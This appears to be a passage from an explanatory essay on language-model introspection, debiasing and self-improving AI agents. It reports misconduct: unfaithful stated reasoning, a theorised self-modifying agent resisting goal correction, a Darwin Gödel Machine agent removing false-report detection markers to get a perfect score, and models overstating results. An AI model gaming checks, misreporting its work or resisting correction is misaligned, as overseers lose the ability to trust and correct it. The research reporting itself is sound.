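- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones took up to about 43 words, as if the injection needed time to pull the model away from "apple".
- When they made the model say the concept's name before the question, this helped it to name the concept more than it helped it to detect the injection.

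Some of the reported detections reflect a general tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model. Even at one of the best settings, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at that setting it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these claims, so the tendency to say yes does not explain all its detections.

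Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can also detect an injection without reporting it. They injected a concept into a smaller Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, removed the injection and then asked about it. The model had a 0.3 percent chance of answering "yes", compared with 0.2 percent when there had been no injection. When they added a document to the prompt explaining how a model might use its earlier internal states and describing Lindsey's findings, the chance rose to 39.9 percent after an injection but only to 0.8 percent without one.

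The model had the information even when its answer didn't show it. When the researchers converted the activations at late layers into the answers they would have produced, they found a strong "yes" that weakened in the last two or three layers. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing. The size of the effect depends heavily on wording. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well even with no document, and best with meaningless filler text. In a larger Llama model, the document on introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

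Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about whether a model can tell which concept was injected into it. When they gave the model a list of nine concepts and the right prompt, they could read the injected one from its late layers. The model picked "programming" almost every time it was injected and "death" 89 percent of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". The injection ended before the question was asked, so it was not acting on the model during the answer. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that its after-effects could have made the word "death" more available without the model recognising anything about its own state. The experiment does not rule out either explanation.

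### How models detect an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how the model Gemma3-27B detects injections. They found that components in the later layers, which they call gates, make the model answer "no" by default. Components nearer the injection respond to many kinds of unusual pattern and switch the gates off. Naming the concept mostly depends on other components in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing an injection and naming it.

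The ability to tell injected trials from normal ones came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability appeared only after training on comparisons between better and worse answers.

Training had also taught Gemma to refuse some requests and, the researchers suspected, to deny having internal states. When they removed the pattern behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Like the experiments with documents in the prompt, this suggests that models often fail to report what they have detected.

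*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in three smaller models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model where it was. The models were right 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. One group of components influenced whether a model reported any position, and a separate group of one or two components influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at position A with the second group's outputs from an injection at position B, the model usually named B.

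But locating an injection may be easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple statistical classifier to read from a model's activations which of nine sentences they had altered. Early in the main phase of the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. By the end of that phase, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. But the classifier beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. Because an injection is so easy to locate, a model could learn to do it without being able to inspect the rest of its reasoning.

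### Is noticing something odd introspection?

A model might report an injection only because something about its state is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* with prompts that told models they were obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. The researchers injected nothing in these trials, but two models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

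Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularity in general. They reserve the word "introspection" for a system that represents facts about its own states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be right every time without representing any such facts. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and is not just a direct translation of it.

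Much of this dispute is about what counts as observing one's own state. A person who feels strange without knowing whether the cause is a drug or bad news has still noticed something about their own state. But the experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that when a model reports being in an odd state, its explanation of the cause deserves much less trust than the report itself. This matters to anyone who hopes that a model will reveal when somebody has tampered with it.

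### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Concept injection shows that some of a model's reports depend on its internal states, but not that the model can describe its ordinary behaviour better than an outsider can. To test that, researchers have compared models with outsiders, much as Morris and colleagues did with people.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, although both models had learned from the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues took this as a sign that the first model had privileged access to information about itself.

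Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked models questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report.

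The two results can both be right. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested for the ability without such training. The studies also compared self-prediction with predictions by different outside models, and a nearly identical model is harder to outperform than an unrelated one. Binder's model may also have predicted itself by simulating its response to the task. Someone can similarly predict what she will order by imagining the menu, without learning why she prefers the fish. Singh and colleagues report that Binder and colleagues recognised this possibility.

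Another comparison with an outside predictor gave no evidence that language models introspect. In earlier experiments, researchers labelled sentences according to patterns in a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the words did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without any access to their activations.

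The best evidence that models can describe how they choose comes from an experiment much like the one with homes and films. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of what people value. But they may have learned facts about the weights during training and recalled them later, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

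### Where people and models fail alike

People and language models can both report some of their states and still be wrong about the processes behind them. Language models have made the same mistake as the shoppers with the stockings. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer.

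Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. People and models both seem to fill gaps in what they can observe of their own reasoning with explanations they have learned from others.

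A state can also influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected "pain" states into language models. The states changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still detect them at the point where a model formed its answer. But the models reported them no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one small excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the models could name the states without error, so the information was available to them.

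Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces its research on Claude by noting that people can report a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their balance. Laserson's *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?* describes an experiment that suggests a similar division in the model. Researchers made Claude name an injected thought when there was none, and it said "elephant", the most active concept in one part of its internal state. When they replaced "elephant" with "lightning" in that part, Claude said "lightning", so its report depended on the internal state. But the researchers had already written the start of the answer, so the swap could be the kind of direct push that Lindsey excludes.

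People and language models can also judge, to some extent, how likely they are to be right. People are often more confident in their better choices, and models can partly estimate what they know. They need not look inward to do this, since some questions look hard to anyone who reads them.

Self-reports are easier to check in language models than in people, because researchers can add a state to a model and see whether its report changes. With people, they mostly have to infer the state from behaviour. But the people choosing homes and films were describing ordinary decisions, and they did better than paid observers. Most of the successes with language models involve artificial disturbances or special training, and small changes in wording can make them disappear.

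People and language models cannot determine by introspection whether something they did not notice has influenced them. Reversing a list and choosing again is a better way to find out whether its order affects the choice.

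## Whether an agent can improve the faculties it reasons with

A person can make a better decision by reversing a list and choosing again, even though their mind works as it did before. But the mind itself can also change, and this matters for bounded optimality, which compares a program only with others that the same machine can run. In the earlier search example, the rule of thumb was the best program until the machine became more than twice as fast, after which the full search was better. So if a mind's machinery changes, we have to judge again whether the mind makes the best use of it.

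An agent can learn to use its existing faculties better, supplement them with tools and other people, or alter the faculties themselves. People have long relied on training and tools, while an artificial agent with access to its own code could in principle rewrite any part of itself.

### Training people against bias

Telling people about a bias is often not enough, as Pronin and colleagues found when they warned students about overrating themselves.

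*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) found that practice with feedback reduced bias more than watching a video. People had a single training session, in which they either watched a video or played a computer game. Players made decisions in a story, learned how biased those decisions had been, and practised avoiding the same mistakes. One experiment covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes) and two other biases, and a second covered anchoring and two more. In both experiments, the games cut bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months or more later. The videos cut it by at least 19 percent at both times.

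These tests resembled the training, and the people taking them had reason to watch for bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training worked when nothing reminded people of bias. They used a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which readers tend to consider only the evidence for going ahead. Some of the 290 graduate students took the training before the case and others after it. Those who trained first were 29 percent less likely to choose the biased solution. This is good evidence that the training transfers, although students were assigned to train first or later by course schedule, not at random.

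Forecasting is an even harder test, because nobody can learn the answers in advance. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) studied volunteers who gave probabilities for political events in four yearly tournaments. Less than an hour of training improved their accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Error was the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so giving 80 percent to an event that did not occur counted as an error of 0.64, and giving it 60 percent counted as 0.36.

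Attempts to strengthen a general faculty have been less successful. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined the results of many studies of working memory training, which drills people in holding information in mind. People improved on tasks like those they had practised, but the review found no convincing evidence that they became better at reasoning, reading or arithmetic than people who had spent the time on other activities. So training seems to work mainly by teaching people what to do in a recognisable kind of situation.

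### Limits that practice can move

Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, argue that some of the limits that theories of bounded optimality take as given can be adjusted. For example, people cannot follow two conversations at once, probably because both conversations need the same language system and interfere with each other there. A shortage of neurons is a less likely explanation, since the brain has billions of them working in parallel. Two separate systems would avoid the interference, but sharing one makes learning faster. Since people need to learn a language quickly and seldom need to follow two conversations, the limit may be worth accepting. But people constantly have to recognise faces, places and objects at the same time, so separate systems may be worthwhile for these tasks even though learning is slower.

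Russell and Subramanian treated a machine's limits as fixed. Musslick and Masís let them change:

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *L*(*c*ₜ, *B*ₜ, *E*)

*B*ₜ stands for the mind's limits at time *t*, *c*ₜ for the mental operations it carries out then, *E* for its environments, and *L* for the way learning turns these into its next set of limits. Practice can change these limits. Brain imaging suggests that people who practise two tasks together learn to represent them separately, so the tasks interfere less with each other. People can also hold more in visual memory by grouping features, though they then recall each feature less precisely.

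Davis and Marcus pointed out that most people struggle to memorise a ten-digit number. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who could at first repeat 7 digits after hearing them once, and 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. His improvement was limited to digits. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

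Moving a limit also takes time that an agent could spend on something else. Suppose that in the search example each second still subtracts 1 point, and that 100 seconds of practice would cut the full search from 5 seconds to 2. The search would then score 8 points per problem, 1 more than the rule of thumb. Practicing would subtract 100 points, so it is worthwhile only if the agent will face more than 100 problems.

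A theorist can restore a fixed standard by treating learning as part of the program, much as Yudkowsky treated a machine's rewriting of its own code as part of its prior. The best program is then the one that does best over a lifetime, including the time spent practising. By this standard, someone can make perfect use of their present abilities and still fall short because they practised too little or practised the wrong things.

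### Writing, mathematics and other people

Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 in their head has to remember 3,760 while working out 282. On paper, both numbers stay where they are, and anyone can check each line. They can also check the total, 4,042, by subtracting 3 × 86 from 50 × 86, since the two methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. Writing down a forecast helps in a similar way, because the forecaster cannot later misremember having been right.

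Other people can catch mistakes in our reasoning that we can't see ourselves. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a version of the problem about testing a rule with four cards. Only 9 percent of those working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If groups succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the problem alone, about 40 percent of them would have succeeded. Discussion therefore seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

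Criticism works less well when the critics share a blind spot. The mathematician George Pólya, in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976), showed how two readers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other 15, with 12 in common. The second reader caught 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60 percent, so the 15 errors found by the second reader are probably about 60 percent of the total, which would be 25. Together they have found 23, leaving about two. This assumes that the readers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the readers will find more of the same errors and underestimate how many remain.

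### A machine that proves its improvements

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program, called a Gödel machine, that can change any part of its own software. It starts with a method for acting in the world and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility function it has to maximise. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on as before. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace all of its software, including the proof searcher.

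Schmidhuber proved that each such change is "globally optimal" in the sense that making it is better than carrying on as before, which includes continuing to search and making any better change the searcher might find later. Suppose a change is worth 80 points over the machine's remaining life, and waiting would lead to one worth 90. The machine should wait if waiting loses it 5 points, since that leaves 85, but it should change now if waiting loses it 20, since that leaves only 70.

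Under the theorem, switching now is better than waiting, but the new program may not be the best possible. The comparison depends on the axioms, utility function and proof searcher that the machine started with. A machine with false axioms about its environment could prove that a disastrous change is beneficial. It must also pass up any improvement that it cannot prove beneficial, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about a successor that reasons as it does.

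Some useful proofs may still be easy. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine could prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install the change, without calculating the total expected utility. The best change can also make the machine less intelligent. If the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher to save time.

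### When the option to change is dangerous

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked what agents would do if they could change themselves in any way at any time. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

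| Type of agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how changes will affect its behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Makes no difference | It adopts goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | No | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Yes | It makes only harmless changes |

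The realistic program does not exploit the bug because it predicts that a version of itself with the new goal would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will also act optimally, judged by the original goals and beliefs, in the situations it actually reaches.

An agent that can modify itself may keep original goals or beliefs that were wrong. It will resist designers who try to correct its goals. It may also remove a built-in habit of exploring at random, because exploration lowers its expected score. An agent with a prior like the one Leike and Hutter built could therefore remove the habit that might have exposed its mistake.

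Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered four slight imperfections in an agent that can modify itself: choosing actions that are not quite the best, having slightly wrong goals, having slightly wrong beliefs, and giving too little weight to the future. Only the first allows the harm from self-modification to grow over time. An agent that has slightly wrong goals but chooses perfectly according to them will never modify itself in a way that is worse by those goals, so its loss stays within a fixed limit.

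The growth depends on the discount factor γ, the weight that an agent gives to each step compared with the one before. If the agent's initial choice falls short of the best possible value by at most ε, the expected loss from step *t* onwards, counted afresh from that step, can be as large as about

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons each day, a good one worth 1 point or a bad one worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, pressing the good button forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. The agent's plan on day 1 has to come within 0.1 of this. It could meet this requirement by choosing a successor for day 2, which chooses one for day 3, and so on, where they all press the good button through day 44 and the bad one after that.

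| Day from which we count | Points lost out of a possible 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.31 |
| 23 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 3.14 |
| 45 | 10 |

Judged on day 1, everything from day 45 onwards is worth less than 0.1 points, so the plan is acceptable. But by day 45 the agent is useless. An agent that could not change itself would never become useless if its fixed way of choosing stayed within 0.1 points of the best on every day.

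Tětek and colleagues proved that this decline can happen in the worst case, not that it usually does. They point out that it matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does, such as designers who added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. In the button example, the designers could prevent the decline by requiring each successor to come within 0.1 of the best value counted from its own first day. The plan would fail this test on day 2, when the shortfall reaches 0.108. But the designers would need to know the successor's whole plan, because anyone watching only its behaviour would see it press the good button for 44 days.

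### Testing changes instead of proving them

Few useful changes to a modern AI system can be proved useful beforehand. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses tests instead of proofs. Its programming agents each combine a language model with the code that gives the model instructions and tools. An agent reads the records of its failed tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if the new version can still edit code. Any archived agent can be selected to produce the next version, but the system favors those with high test scores and few offspring.

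After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing it all, and to make several attempts and pick the best. Progress soon slowed when the original agent did all the editing. It also suffered when the researchers kept only the latest version, because one bad edit made later ones harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

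The best score is therefore a poor guide to which agent to develop further. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead judged each agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while another passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. The first agent has the better score, but it and its descendants together pass only 32 percent of their tests, compared with 64 percent for the second agent and its descendants. This measure correlated with agents' long-term potential at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two sets of tasks, while earlier systems' measures reached at most 0.44. The new system scored 56.7 percent on its SWE-bench tasks with less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

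Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Some agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. One noted that it had overcorrected and was accepting 94 percent of the research papers it was supposed to judge. To test whether these additions helped on other tasks, the researchers took improvement procedures that agents had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to improve an agent that grades mathematics.

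| What the researchers transferred | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the agent that did the earlier tasks | 10 points |
| Only the improvement procedure | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the best evidence here that a system can get better at improving itself. But part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, and the original agent scored zero because it didn't. In longer runs that let the improvement procedure keep changing, agents starting from scratch reached 61 percent and those with a transferred start reached 64 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

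*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on programming tasks. Before making a change, its agents compare either their own attempts at two different tasks or their own attempt at a task with another agent's. This narrows down the cause of a failure. If an agent fails one task that requires searching, planning and editing, and another that requires editing and testing, a fault common to both is probably in the editing. Changing only the code around a fixed language model raised its Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent, and the same code brought a different model to 96.9 percent. The first model started out much stronger than the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the two systems' scores do not show which method is better.

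All these systems keep the language model itself fixed and have mostly found better ways to use it and better tools for it, much as a person does with training and a notebook. *Hyperagents* comes closest to changing how a system improves itself, but its main experiments keep the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more open-ended such a process becomes, the harder it is to ensure that it keeps improving rather than degenerating.

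Fixed tests do not prevent cheating. Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, described a trial in which agents had to stop falsely reporting that they had used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports.

### AI systems that do AI research

To improve the language model itself, an AI system would have to do some of the work of the researchers who train such models. Companies already use AI for much of this work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above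 the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, which The News International covered, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This account is more optimistic than the October one, but both could be true. AI could contribute a great deal while progress stays steady if further advances are also getting harder to find. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73 days.

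In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested a more demanding part of the work by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

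The first two models' write-ups also overstated their results. A system that relied on such reports to decide which changes to keep could go on altering itself without improving much, so it would need independent tests of each change's effects.
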